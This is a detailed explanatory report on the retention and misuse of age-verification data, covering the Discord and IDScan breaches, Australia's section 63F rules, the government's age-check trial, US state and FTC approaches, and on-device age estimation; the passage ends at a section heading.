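A platform may have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence of an age check, such as reconsidering a decision, catching people who reuse a borrowed document, or proving to a regulator that it performs its checks. These reasons rarely justify keeping the photo itself.

A reviewer needs the ID image while deciding an appeal. Afterwards, the platform can record the date, the type of document, the result and who made the decision. If the user challenges the result again, they can resubmit the document. Managers may want to recheck reviewers' work, so it is reasonable to keep a small sample of images for a few days. That does not explain why photos from 70,000 users were stored, unless Discord had a very large backlog of undecided appeals.

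To catch reuse, a platform can store a code computed from the document number instead of the document:

code = *H*(*k*, document number)

Here *H* is a cryptographic function that is very hard to reverse and *k* is a secret key. The same passport always produces the same code, so the platform would notice one adult's passport unlocking 50 accounts. Without the key, a thief could compute the code for each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers and look up the match. Even with the key, the code is still personal data, and it links all the accounts that one person has verified. The method also misses a forger who invents a new number each time. For suspected forgeries, keeping the image itself is easier to justify if it is stored separately and deleted by a set deadline, though Yoti's fine shows that regulators may object to long retention even then.

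Platforms need the ID image least for proving compliance. A regulator mainly wants to know which method a platform uses, how often it fails and whether the checks take place. The platform can show this with logs and tests with volunteers. Biometric Update pointed out that none of the authorities behind the age-check rules required or recommended storing ID documents, and that the report on Australia's technology trial had criticised over-retention a few weeks before the breach.

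When a Discord user now proves their age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe keeps the last four digits to meet its legal obligations, according to Discord. Neither Discord nor k-ID sees the card details.

A reader commenting on Biometric Update's article proposed extending the no-storage rule to appeals and having someone other than the platform handle them. Deleting the photos would have helped more than moving the appeals, because a specialist that kept appeal photos for dozens of platforms would be an even more attractive target than Discord's support desk.

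### What Discord changed

Discord cut off 5CA's access after the breach and later stopped working with the company. It also moved appeals out of the ticketing system in stages. In one version of the instructions, titled *Help! I'm over 13 years old but I got locked out*, users scanned their ID and took a selfie inside the app, but could still contact support if that failed. In the current version, banned users can choose among several methods in the app and retry if the first result is wrong. The instructions no longer include sending a photo to support staff.

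In February 2026, Discord announced plans to extend age checks worldwide starting in March, but postponed them on 24 February after users protested. It promised that before going ahead it would offer more ways to prove age, publish details of its vendors and explain how its automatic age estimates work.

The worldwide rollout began in the week of 22 September 2026, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*. Discord now infers most users' ages from signals such as how old the account is and which kinds of servers it has joined. It says that it does not read users' messages to do this, and that more than 90% of users will not have to confirm their age. Users whose age it cannot infer can use a credit card, an age range from Apple or Google, a passport in Google Wallet, a face scan on their own device or an ID scan, though not every option is available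 everywhere. Discord has reduced the need for documents partly by reusing account data it already had.

This is a substantial improvement on the old appeal, but it could still affect many people. EFF says Discord has over 200 million monthly users, so the remaining 10% could be as many as 20 million people. If all of them took a check that wrongly refused 2%, 400,000 would need another method. The true number should be much lower, because many users never try to open age-restricted content, and a credit card or an age range from Apple would let many others avoid showing an ID.

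Discord's promises are also less clear about checks that fail. Its help page says documents are deleted "as soon as your age group is confirmed", which does not cover a check that ends without confirming an age group. Further down, the page promises deletion once the check "is complete", which may include failed checks. Discord could remove the doubt by stating a maximum retention period for every check, successful or not.

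The page also says that retries may be limited, and it does not describe a human review for someone who fails every method. As a result, fewer documents reach support staff, but a person with an unusual document may have no remedy. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, tells organisations in its *Privacy guidance on age assurance technologies* (2026) to make complaints easy and to collect minimal data. A platform could do both by letting a trained reviewer see the document briefly in a system that cannot save it.

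### The legal aftermath

Discord said it had notified data protection authorities and was working with law enforcement. A user, Jacqueline Uceta, sued the company in a federal court in California on 7 October 2025, four days after it announced the breach. In her proposed class action, *Uceta v. Discord, Inc* (2025), she accuses Discord of failing to take basic security measures and of breaching the Federal Trade Commission Act, according to *Class Action Claims Discord Failed to Prevent Data Breach*. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

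No data protection authority appears to have published a decision on the breach as of early December 2026. Discord's users still have no public ruling on whether the company was entitled to keep their ID photos in its support system for as long as it did, whereas Yoti's users in Spain have one on how long Yoti kept their data.

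## How driver's licence scans held by IDScan came to be sold

IDScan stores scans of identity documents as a normal part of its business, whereas Discord's stolen ID photos had accumulated in a support system built for other purposes. The Louisiana company, also known as IDScan.net, sells equipment and software that businesses use to check customers' documents at a door or counter. Whittaker (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that when staff scan a card, IDScan's cloud stores the scan and uses it to verify later ones. In late August 2026, a criminal marketplace called Nexus advertised more than 153 million driver's licences from the United States and Canada. Brian Krebs (2026), a journalist who covers computer crime, traced them to IDScan.

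### How Krebs found the source

On 31 August, a source told Krebs about an advertisement for Nexus on Exploit, a Russian cybercrime forum. The seller was offering Krebs's own Virginia licence as a free sample. The record's six images showed the front and back of the card in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. The file names included a date in June 2025, when Krebs flew to a family funeral.

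Krebs searched for more than a dozen friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine. All nine had been travelling on or very close to the dates in their records. He first suspected airports, but he had shown a passport at security that day, and two federal employees in the group had also used other identification. One person had not flown but had rented a car from Hertz, as had the two federal employees. The timestamps for Krebs's licence and his mother's were a few seconds apart, and they had handed their cards to the same Hertz employee at the same time.

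The scan of privacy researcher Zach Edwards's licence suggested a connection to a second business. It dated from a trip to Las Vegas during which he did not rent a car. He had shown his licence at the airport, at his hotel and at a cannabis dispensary run by Planet 13, but the dispensary was the only place he was sure had scanned it. IDScan had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet 13 in 2022. IDScan also listed Hertz as a customer and stated in its documentation that its technology scans cards in infrared and ultraviolet light.

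Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but together they pointed to a supplier that two unrelated businesses shared. IDScan then confirmed, in a notice dated 4 September, that someone might have copied customer information from its cloud. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reported that the notice's web page contained an instruction to search engines not to list it.

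IDScan has not said outright that the records on Nexus were its own, but it wrote in the notice that "full access to the information required payment". This seems more likely to describe Nexus, which let buyers preview a record and charged them for the rest, than a ransom demand, which is how Whittaker read it. If it does describe Nexus, IDScan has come close to confirming the link.

### In-person checks and online safety laws

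All the scans that Krebs traced to a business appear to come from in-person checks. Planet 13 checked Edwards's age because it had to establish that its customers were old enough to buy cannabis, not because of an online safety law. Hertz's checks were for car rentals. According to the latest version of IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the breach affected only VeriScan, the platform the company's customers use for age checks and visitor records.

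In the opinion piece *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, Kolas (2026) criticises age-check laws but acknowledges that nobody has tied the breach to laws on social media. He notes that IDScan also sells remote ID checks and tracks state bills on age verification. The case is relevant to online checks because a website can ask for the same driver's licence, and the vendor that checks it also has to decide whether to keep the image. A phone camera normally can't take the infrared and ultraviolet pictures, but an online check often adds a selfie.

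The intruder copied documents from a company's cloud. Some age checks never send a document to anyone, and the breach is much stronger evidence against those that do, especially if the vendor keeps the document. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim in *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* that "There is no safe age verification" (Masnick, 2026).

### Why 153 million licences became 13 million people

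Besides the licences, Nexus advertised over 10 million ID cards, over 3 million travel or international documents, and some 579,000 medical cards, including cards for buying cannabis. Krebs tested the total by running a blank search, which returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each:

11,500,000 × 15 = 172,500,000 records

This count of entries fits the seller's claims, but it comes from a database that the seller controlled. Some entries could have been duplicates, and not every entry included a picture.

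IDScan's first public estimate was much lower, at 13 to 15 million people affected. Whittaker reported that the company gave this estimate in a filing with the Illinois attorney general on 17 September. Gonzales (2026) also reported a figure of 13 million in *IDScan Breach Filing*. IDScan called its estimate preliminary and did not explain how it had counted.

The most likely reason for the gap is that Nexus counted scans and IDScan counted people. A dispensary may scan a regular customer's licence on every visit. If both figures are right, each person had about 10 to 12 licence records on average, which is high for people who occasionally rent a car but plausible for regular customers of a dispensary or bar. According to *The IDScan data breach* (Frigo, 2026), if every licence belonged to a different American driver, Nexus would have covered about 64% of the country's licensed drivers.

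Krebs's search suggests that IDScan's estimate of 15 million people could be too low. That would be about 6% of the 240 million licensed US drivers, so a search for 15 random drivers should find about one. Krebs searched for about 15 friends and relatives and found nine. They were not a random sample, and people who travel often are more likely to rent cars, but the difference is large enough that IDScan should explain its method.

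The dates also conflict. IDScan said in its notice that the intruder had access from 4 April to 2 September 2026, but gave the start as 1 April in its Illinois filing. The sellers claimed to have been copying new data for over a year. By IDScan's account, Krebs's scan from June 2025 had been in its cloud for at least nine months before the intruder got in. If the sellers' claim is true, they may have copied the scan soon after he handed over his card, and IDScan failed to notice them for much longer than it has admitted.

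IDScan says it performs more than 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day. Five months of checks would produce about 105 million records, far fewer than the 153 million the sellers claimed. Unless the sellers inflated their total, they must have copied older scans or had access for longer than IDScan says. Krebs also saw the number of licences on Nexus rise by almost 400,000 in a day. One day's checks could account for that increase, although the sellers could also have been uploading scans they had stolen earlier.

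### Why IDScan still had the scans

IDScan's customers decide what VeriScan collects and how long it keeps the data, but IDScan sets the defaults. Its help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?* says new accounts collect everything, including high-resolution scans of both sides of the card, and keep all records. An older page, *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*, also says "Everything is configured to do this by default".

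Customers can have records deleted automatically after a set period, from eight hours to one year. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reported on 2 December that customers on the cheapest plan could not change this setting. The help page now lists automatic deletion for every plan, so IDScan may have changed the page or the product. Customers on the cheapest plan still cannot choose to collect only anonymised data.

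The help page also gives businesses a reason to keep the data: scans provide demographic information that "can be valuable to analyze for retail and marketing purposes". A bar that used its age checks this way would be reusing the data even without a breach. IDScan advertises this use, but there is no public count of how many customers do it.

Federal law restricts the copying of US military IDs, so IDScan's VeriScan deletes images of them automatically unless a customer turns this off. IDScan could therefore have made deletion the default for ordinary licences too, but no comparable law required it to.

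According to Krebs, the casino company Caesars Entertainment said that it had stopped using VeriScan in February 2025, had no active accounts at the time of the breach and "did not authorize IDScan.net to retain data from its accounts". IDScan's website still listed Caesars as a client. IDScan told Caesars that the breach should not affect it, and nobody has shown that scans from Caesars casinos were on Nexus. But Caesars had to rely on IDScan's word, because a former customer cannot easily check what data a supplier has kept.

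Record-keeping laws don't fully explain the practice either. US banks have to identify their customers, but according to Frigo, the federal rule requires them to keep a description of the document, and keeping an image is optional. He co-founded Zyphe, which sells identity checks that don't upload document images, so he benefits if businesses stop storing scans.

### How much deletion would have helped

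As with Discord's appeal photos, the number of records in storage is the number of checks per day multiplied by the number of days the company keeps each record. IDScan reports about 700,000 checks a day. If every check produced one record and IDScan deleted it after a day, the company would hold about 700,000 records at any time. If it kept each record for a year, it would hold about 256 million. This is a simplified upper estimate, because customers choose different settings and some checks may leave no record in the cloud.

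Deletion helps most against a thief who gets in, copies everything and leaves. An intruder who stays for *t* days takes the existing records and can also copy each new one as it arrives:

records stolen = *r* × (*T* + *t*)

| Time the intruder stays | Stolen with deletion after one day | Stolen with storage for a year | Reduction from deleting after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 million | 256 million | 99.5% |
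| 151 days, as IDScan's notice says | 106 million | 361 million | 71% |
| 365 days | 256 million | 511 million | 50% |

If the sellers really copied new scans for over a year, they would have collected more than 250 million records even if IDScan had deleted scans daily. Deleting them after eight hours would barely have slowed a program that copied new records every hour. To prevent this kind of theft, IDScan would have had to detect the intruder sooner or keep the images out of its cloud.

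IDScan learned of the breach from the FBI and other outside sources around the day Krebs published his report. It then restricted or shut down some of its APIs, the connections other software uses to request data from its systems. Whittaker thinks this may indicate how the hackers took so much data. If they used a connection meant for customers, encrypting the stored scans might not have helped, because the system would have decrypted them for what looked like an ordinary request.

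An earlier incident involved AU10TIX, an Israeli company that checks identities for clients including Uber and TikTok. In June 2024, 404 Media reported that the company had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. The login details gave access to a system with links to images of identity documents. There is no documented large-scale theft or criminal use of the documents. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data, but it has not published enough of its access records for outsiders to check.

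### What criminals can do with a licence scan

A licence scan gives a thief a name, address, birth date, licence number and portrait in one file. Larry Baldwin of the security firm Cybera, who found his own licence on Nexus, told Krebs that licences are commonly used to prove identity when someone opens a new line of credit. A thief could also upload the scan to another company's identity check. A scan of a genuine card may be enough if that company asks only for a picture of the licence. If it also asks for a selfie, the thief has to get past the face comparison and liveness check, perhaps with an artificial face made from the portrait.

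IDScan took the infrared and ultraviolet images to detect fake cards, but they could also help criminals make better physical forgeries. The images show features that document scanners look for and that ordinary light does not reveal. A forger can copy these features from the images and compare a fake card with them under each light. Experts warned Krebs that such forgeries could defeat automated checks.

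Criminals have used stolen personal data to get real licences. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *DL Security Incident* (2023) describes how they opened fraudulent accounts on the state's website with information stolen elsewhere, without breaking into the department's own systems. The state then sent replacement licences to the wrong people. The notice does not mention stolen scans, but a scan contains much of the personal information such a scheme might need.

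There is less evidence of fraud committed with the IDScan records themselves. An anonymous reader who had bought a car from Hertz told Krebs that someone had used the reader's licence to remove the security features from a bank account. The story is unverified, and the thief could have obtained the licence elsewhere. IDScan says it knows of no misuse resulting from the breach. That statement can only refer to what buyers did later, since offering the licences for sale is itself misuse.

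Some people could be in physical danger. Baldwin mentioned people fleeing domestic violence and witnesses living under new identities, who can change their names much more easily than their faces. Anyone with enough of the portraits could compare a photo of someone against all of them and get an address with the match. The timestamps could reveal where someone had been. Nexus offered the licences of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and an assistant director of the FBI. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reported that members of Congress, in their letter to IDScan, warned that foreign adversaries could use commercial data linked to government credentials to infer how Americans behave.

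A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it. Replacing a driver's licence takes longer, costs money and leaves the person's face and birth date unchanged. The old scan may also keep working, because a company that looks only at the image and doesn't check with the state won't know the licence has been replaced. IDScan has offered free credit monitoring, which can alert people to new loans in their name but can't stop others from using the scan.

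### Investigations, lawsuits and gaps in the law

The FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation on 1 September, and Nexus went offline soon after Krebs's report. Buyers or sellers may still have copies. As of early December, the FBI does not appear to have announced any arrests or published findings. IDScan says its own investigation is continuing.

Customers began suing almost immediately. eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver’s License Breach* (2026) describes plaintiffs from four states who had shown their licences to businesses that used IDScan. Frigo counted nine proposed class actions against the company in Louisiana's federal court between 2 and 4 September. Law360's *Pot Co. Planet 13 Sued Over Alleged ID Scan Data Breach* reports a proposed class action against Planet 13 over scans from its Las Vegas store. No court appears to have decided yet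 how a business and its vendor should share responsibility.

On 23 November, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other identity-check companies. They asked how the companies secure, share and retain data, and urged them to collect and keep less of it, though the letter does not oblige them to do so.

IDScan does not seem unusual in keeping scans. In his December report, Krebs cites a review of 26 vendors by The Industry Group, which follows the market for ID scanners. Ten of the vendors published nothing about how long they keep ID images. Others offered ways to avoid storing them, but often only in expensive plans or deep in the documentation. Craig Keefner, an analyst at the group, expects vendors will eventually make "we keep nothing" the standard offer and charge extra for storage.

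State laws do little to make vendors delete ID scans. Keefner told Krebs that Illinois requires cannabis dispensaries to scan every customer's ID but sets no deadline for deleting the image. Texas requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers within a year, but the rule covers measurements such as face geometry, not photographs of licences. Arizona forbids keeping the evidence from an age check, but only for adult websites, so the law would not cover a licence scanned at a shop counter.

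## Australia's legal ban on reusing age-check data

Australia's rule on age-check data covers only social media. Arizona's deletion rule also covers only one kind of service, but Australia's limits how companies may use the data as well as how long they may keep it. Parliament included the rule in the *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024*, which set a minimum age of 16 for accounts. It is now section 63F of the Online Safety Act.

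### What section 63F forbids

The section applies to any organisation holding personal information collected to keep under-16s off a social media platform, even if that was only one reason for collecting it. It therefore covers outside vendors as well as platforms. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Guidance on Part 4A (Social Media Minimum Age)* (2025), it also covers small businesses, which Australia's Privacy Act generally exempts.

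An organisation may use or disclose the information only:

- to determine whether the person is under 16;
- with the person's consent;
- under certain exceptions in privacy law, for example to obey a subpoena, respond to a security breach, deal with a health emergency or help an enforcement body.

Australia's ordinary privacy rules also allow related uses that a person would reasonably expect, and the GDPR has its compatibility test. Section 63F has neither, so a company cannot defend a new use by arguing that it is close to the original one. Even training an age estimator on users' selfies appears to need consent, because the permitted purpose is to find out whether "the individual" is under 16, and training helps the company judge other people. The OAIC lists training and quality assurance among the practices to avoid without consent.

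Consent must be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it easily. The OAIC reads "unambiguous" as ruling out opt-outs and pre-selected settings, so a pre-ticked box like Yoti's would fail. It also tells companies to ask for consent on a separate screen from the age check. In its example, a 22-year-old agrees to share his "16+" result with a linked music community, which receives a single-use token without his name or birth date and deletes it within seven days.

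Organisations must destroy the information once they have used it for the purposes they collected it for. The OAIC explains that this is stricter than the ordinary rule, because removing the name from a record is not enough and a company can't keep the record because it might be useful to the business later. Companies should destroy selfies, documents and face templates immediately, including any copies in temporary storage. They may keep a small record for a limited time as evidence of the check or to handle complaints and fraud. That record should contain only the yes-or-no result, the method, the vendor, the time and a reference that can't link the user across services. The Act doesn't set a limit in days, so each company has to choose and justify its own.

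The guidance also describes an appeal process very different from Discord's old one. A wrongly refused user uploads a picture of an identity document with everything masked except the birth date. One reviewer can view the picture but not download it. The system destroys it as soon as the reviewer decides, or after 30 days if no one has reviewed it.

The hardest cases involve a document that serves two purposes, such as an age check and an anti-money-laundering check on a creator the platform pays. The OAIC accepts that a company may keep such data until the last genuine purpose is over, but warns against "purpose padding", or adding vague aims like research or product improvement to justify keeping more. It recommends a separate record for each legal duty. The Act is less clear, because its destruction rule refers to "purposes" in the plural, while its rule on use permits only one without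 consent or an exception. No court appears to have settled how the two rules fit together.

The Act originally set a maximum fine of A$49.5 million for a platform that fails to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s out, and the same maximum for one that demands government identification without offering a reasonable alternative. Section 63F has no fine of its own, but a breach counts as an interference with privacy under the Privacy Act, so the person can complain and the OAIC can take enforcement action. For a serious interference, a court can fine a company A$50 million, or more if its gains or turnover were large enough. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, notes that privacy law already allowed turnover-based penalties when online safety law did not.

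The OAIC can also publish a statement that a platform has broken section 63F. This power covers only platforms, although a vendor may hold the selfies.

### Data the platform already had

Whether section 63F applies depends on why a company collected the data, and platforms collected most of their data long before they had to check ages. The OAIC's guidance treats old data and new results differently:

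| Data | Does section 63F cover it? | What the platform may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A selfie taken for the age check | Yes | Check the age, then destroy it |
| A birth date given at sign-up years ago | No | Keep using it under ordinary privacy rules |
| Posts and photos used to infer age | No | Keep using them under ordinary privacy rules |
| A new "16+" label based on any of these | Yes | Use it for the age rule and destroy it when no longer needed |

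The exemption is sensible, because if section 63F covered everything a platform looked at, a platform that inferred someone's age from their holiday photos would have to destroy the photos. But it also means that the law interferes least with companies that already know the most about their users. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta uses AI to scan posts, bios and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Under the OAIC's reading, Meta must keep the resulting age label out of its advertising systems, but section 63F does not stop it from using the birthday post itself for advertising.

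Ordinary privacy rules still apply to the scanning. A platform needs consent, a related purpose that users would reasonably expect, or legal authority. The OAIC accepts that the duty to keep under-16s out can provide that authority. It recommends starting with less revealing signals. An account opened twelve years ago almost certainly doesn't belong to a 15-year-old, so the platform doesn't need to read its posts. The OAIC also advises against constant monitoring and long-lived behavioural profiles. A platform could otherwise build such a profile to infer age, then claim that it had existed for other reasons all along.

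Section 63F also does not cover most age checks for other services. On 9 March 2026, new duties to check ages took effect under industry codes on age-restricted material. By then, the OAIC had seen "significant growth" in checks outside social media. If a vendor scanned the same person's face for a social network and for a pornography site, section 63F would protect only the social network scan. Ordinary privacy law, which has looser rules on related uses and deletion, would apply to the other.

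### The government's technology trial

Before the age limit took effect, the Australian government commissioned a trial to find out whether age checks could work without compromising privacy. The contractor was the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British body that had certified Discord's partner k-ID. It published the results in August 2025 in *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025). The trial covered 48 providers and, by the government's count, more than 60 technologies.

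Providers wrote "practice statements" describing what their products did, and the evaluators judged whether those descriptions were fair. They also assessed how ready each product was for use and ran field trials in schools. They did not test every product in the same way, because a sample was enough to find out whether each type of technology worked. Biometric Update reported that 13 companies took part in the age estimation tests.

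The trial concluded that Australia could check ages "privately, efficiently and effectively", and that providers handled data robustly and securely. It found an advantage in separating the vendor from the website, since specialist vendors more clearly used the data only to produce an age result. However, the report based its praise for data handling on the privacy policies and practice statements it collected. Such documents can reveal reuse, as Yoti's did, but they cannot prove that a company uses the data only as stated.

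The trial's evaluators were worried that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a particular person had proved their age. According to a passage quoted by Biometric Update, a minority of providers kept "full biometric or document data for all users", although nobody had required or requested it. The retained data would make searches technically possible, but the evaluators reported no case in which police had used such a tool. They did not name the providers involved.

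The providers seem to have been guessing what regulators would ask for. Iain Corby of the vendors' association AVPA, quoted in Biometric Update, found it "hard to think of a regulator that does require this at present" and said the association tries to remove such requirements from draft laws. The trial called for explicit rules on retention and on when police or coroners may request data. Two months later the OAIC addressed part of this by telling companies not to keep selfies or documents "just in case". It also noted that the online safety regulator does not expect platforms to keep personal information as a record of individual checks. Police access still depends on the general exceptions in privacy law.

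John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in mid-August 2025 over concerns about the preliminary report and its accompanying press release. His group said that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's technology-friendly claims, and that the final report had vindicated its criticism. It called the retracing tools "an absolute nightmare" for privacy and security.

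The favourable conclusion and the finding on retention can both be true, because a company that stores faces can still sell a technology that works without storing them. The Age Check Certification Scheme says near the start of its report that the trial did not assess compliance with the law and could not give the providers any kind of clearance, so the headline that age checks can be private does not establish that the 48 providers' checks are private. It recommends independent audits and certification for individual products. This advice may be sensible, but the scheme sells certification and so has a commercial interest in it.

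### What certification can show

According to the trial's report, ISO/IEC 27566-1 is part of a strong basis for certifying vendors. It is the framework document in a series of international standards for age assurance systems, and it was in final draft when the trial reported. Other parts cover technical approaches and how to compare systems.

A certificate can be better evidence than a privacy policy if the auditor has access to the system. The auditor can read the settings that control deletion, submit test selfies and look for copies in storage and backups. They can also check whether staff who build new models can open the images. Such an audit could detect a vendor that keeps every document by default, or one whose deletion program has stopped working.

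A rarer problem is easier to miss. Suppose a vendor wrongly keeps a share *p* of its selfies and an auditor examines *n* randomly chosen checks. The chance that the auditor finds nothing wrong is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the vendor keeps 1% of selfies, an auditor who examines 300 checks has about a 5% chance of missing every kept selfie. If it keeps 0.1%, perhaps because its fraud team saves a few suspicious faces, that chance rises to 74%. In a million checks, that vendor would keep 1,000 selfies.

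A larger sample does not help an auditor catch changes made after the audit. A vendor can pass in March and switch on a new fraud report in April. An auditor also can't easily learn about past training from stored images, because a vendor may delete a selfie after training on it and keep the adjusted model. The auditor would need the training records. A certificate also covers only the systems within its scope. Thieves took Discord users' documents from Discord's support system, not from the certified vendor.

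Corby's proposal in Biometric Update that using a certified product should be "sufficient defence to lawsuits and enforcement action" goes too far. Choosing a certified vendor is a sensible precaution, and a court could give a platform credit for it. But a complete defence would protect the platform even if the vendor changed its practice soon after the audit.

### Enforcement since December 2025

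Two regulators enforce the minimum-age law. The eSafety Commissioner makes sure platforms keep children out, and the OAIC enforces section 63F. Almost all their public action so far has concerned children getting onto platforms.

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), its first compliance report, appeared in March. It found that some platforms had encouraged children to take an age check even though they had already declared that they were under 16. Some also let children repeat the same check until they got a "16+" result. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* adds that reporting routes were poor and that platforms did too little to stop children opening new accounts. The regulator treated these as failures to keep children out, but the first two also created unnecessary data. If the check was a face scan, a child who passed on the fifth attempt had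 given a vendor five scans, when the declared age could have settled the matter without any.

In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said eSafety was preparing a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. eSafety had not filed it by 20 October, according to Stanciuc. The Nightly's *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban as maximum penalty doubled* reported that no platform had yet paid a fine under the law when the government announced tougher penalties earlier in the year.

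Those changes doubled the maximum fine for breaching the minimum age to A$99 million, as Albanese and Wells had proposed in *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. The changes also gave eSafety stronger powers to demand evidence, including from age-check vendors and app stores. A Senate committee backed the bill in August but acknowledged concerns that the powers were broad enough to reach children and parents, according to MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026). In November, Parliament passed a wider law with potential fines in the billions for failing to prevent foreseeable online harms, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

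The heavier fines give platforms more reason to check ages thoroughly, and the new powers could give vendors more reason to keep proof of those checks. Those who ran the trial were also concerned about vendors anticipating regulators' needs in this way. eSafety can limit the risk by asking for error rates, test results and the minimal records that the OAIC allows, and by making clear that it won't ask for faces or documents.

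On the privacy side, the OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had used its new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time. Nobody appears to have been fined for breaking section 63F before then. That may mean that companies are obeying the rule, but it would look much the same if they were breaking it in secret, because most breaches happen where users can't see them:

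| Possible breach | Evidence it would leave | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A platform makes consent to reuse a condition of signing up | The sign-up screen | Any user |
| A vendor keeps selfies after the check | The files | An auditor, an investigator, an employee or a thief |
| A vendor trains a model on selfies | Training records, if it kept them | An employee, or an investigator who demands the records |
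| A platform uses "16+" labels to target advertising | Logs of which systems read the labels | An employee, or an investigator with access to the logs |

A user has the right to complain about any of these, but would normally have grounds to suspect only the first. The OAIC could make the others easier to detect by requiring companies to store age-check results separately and log every system that reads them. Its guidance already recommends separate storage, and includes an example of a platform that blocks its advertising and machine learning systems from accessing the results. But the guidance lets companies mix the data with other records for a legitimate business reason, while warning that this makes compliance harder to prove.

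The Act also requires the government to commission an independent review by December 2027. The review must consider whether the privacy protections are adequate. The reviewers will need a way to find out what vendors did with the data, because complaints would mostly cover practices that users could see.

### Texas and the Federal Trade Commission

Texas put a price on keeping the data. Its age-check law for pornography sites, HB 1181, forbids websites and their vendors to retain identifying information and allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each instance. If a site covered by the law kept 70,000 identity documents, the number of Discord users whose ID photos were stolen, the theoretical maximum would be:

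70,000 × $10,000 = $700 million

In *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, Liu and Scheffler (2026) compared the laws of 25 US states. They count 18 that prohibit keeping personal information after the check and five, including Texas, that prohibit keeping it at any time. Only Virginia's law has no privacy requirement. They also found that 16 states, including Texas, accept traditional identity documents. Texas has no equivalent of Australia's rule that a platform asking for government identification must offer another way to check age.

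A ban on retention is easier to enforce than a ban on reuse, because an investigator only has to find a stored licence, not prove what the company meant to do with it. A sample of stolen data can also expose the company, as happened to IDScan when licences were offered for sale. But the Texas attorney general, who enforces the law, still needs a reason to investigate, and a company that keeps documents illegally is unlikely to report itself.

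The Texas approach also does not cover reuse that finishes before deletion. A vendor could compare a name with a watchlist in seconds, or use a selfie for one training step, and then delete the original. Section 63F would prohibit both uses without consent or an exception. A strict ban on holding data could make appeals difficult, because a human reviewer needs to see the evidence for at least a few minutes. Australia's rule allows for this by requiring destruction only once the data has served its purpose.

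In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. A website that scans faces to identify children may therefore break the law by collecting the scans. In a 2026 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would not enforce the consent requirement against companies that collect data solely to determine age, provided they use it for nothing else and delete it promptly.

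Companies lose the policy's benefit if they reuse the data. This incentive is useful but weaker than a statutory ban, because the FTC can withdraw a policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law. COPPA also protects only children under 13, so if a vendor trained a model on a 30-year-old's selfie, the FTC would need another legal basis to act, such as a false promise to the user. The FTC can demand internal records once it opens an investigation, and it uncovered Everalbum's training on users' photographs, but parents have no practical way to tell whether a company has met the policy's conditions. They might notice that a site had scanned their child's face, but not that the vendor still had the scan a month later.

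## The EU age app and checks made on the user's own device

Texas and the FTC can act against misuse of age-check data only if they find out about it. Some age checks are designed to leave companies with very little data to misuse. In one design, the phone estimates the user's age from a picture that never leaves the device. In another, an organisation that has confirmed the user's age signs a proof of age that doesn't include the user's name. Both still require software or a person to examine a face or a document at some point, and the risk of misuse depends largely on where that happens.

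### Estimating age on the phone

Discord says face scans for its age check never leave the user's device. In this kind of design, the phone loads the age model, records the face, runs a liveness check and makes the estimate. The recording and the numbers the model computes from it stay in the phone's memory until the app deletes them. The service needs only a result, such as "18 or over", and a way to link it to the right account. It would have no faces from these checks for anyone to steal, train on or subpoena.

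An outsider can partly test such a claim. A simple way is to put the phone in flight mode once the model has loaded. If the app still produces an estimate, the phone must be computing it. The app could upload the recording later, though, so the tester also has to watch the traffic after the connection returns. Even a short video usually takes up hundreds of kilobytes, which would stand out next to a result of a few bytes. A face template is much easier to miss. If it consists of 512 numbers of four bytes each, its size is:

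512 × 4 = 2,048 bytes

That is small enough to go unnoticed in an app's routine traffic. To rule it out, a tester has to decrypt the traffic or read the code, and many apps are built to make decryption difficult, to protect users from eavesdroppers. An update could also change the app after the test. Even so, on-device processing is easier to verify than a promise to delete images from a server. Without a published test, Discord's users still have to trust the company.

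Fraud control gives vendors a reason to move the check back to their servers. The user may be a teenager who wants to pass, and a server that receives only "18 or over" can't easily tell a genuine result from a forged one. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, a security analysis of the EU's age app published in August 2026, describes the same weakness in passport checks done entirely on the phone. The user can manipulate the process, and the organisation relying on it gets "no independent evidence that the checks were performed".

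If the phone uploads the recording, the vendor can examine it on a machine the user doesn't control. The vendor can also look for repeated faces, as Entrust's fraud tool does, but to do so it must again keep a collection of faces. As a compromise, the phone can send a signed statement that it is running an unaltered copy of the app. The recording then stays on the phone, but the vendor learns something about the device, and people with old or modified phones may fail the check. The vendor also can't tell from the statement whether the same adult has helped many teenagers pass.

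### How the EU app proves an age

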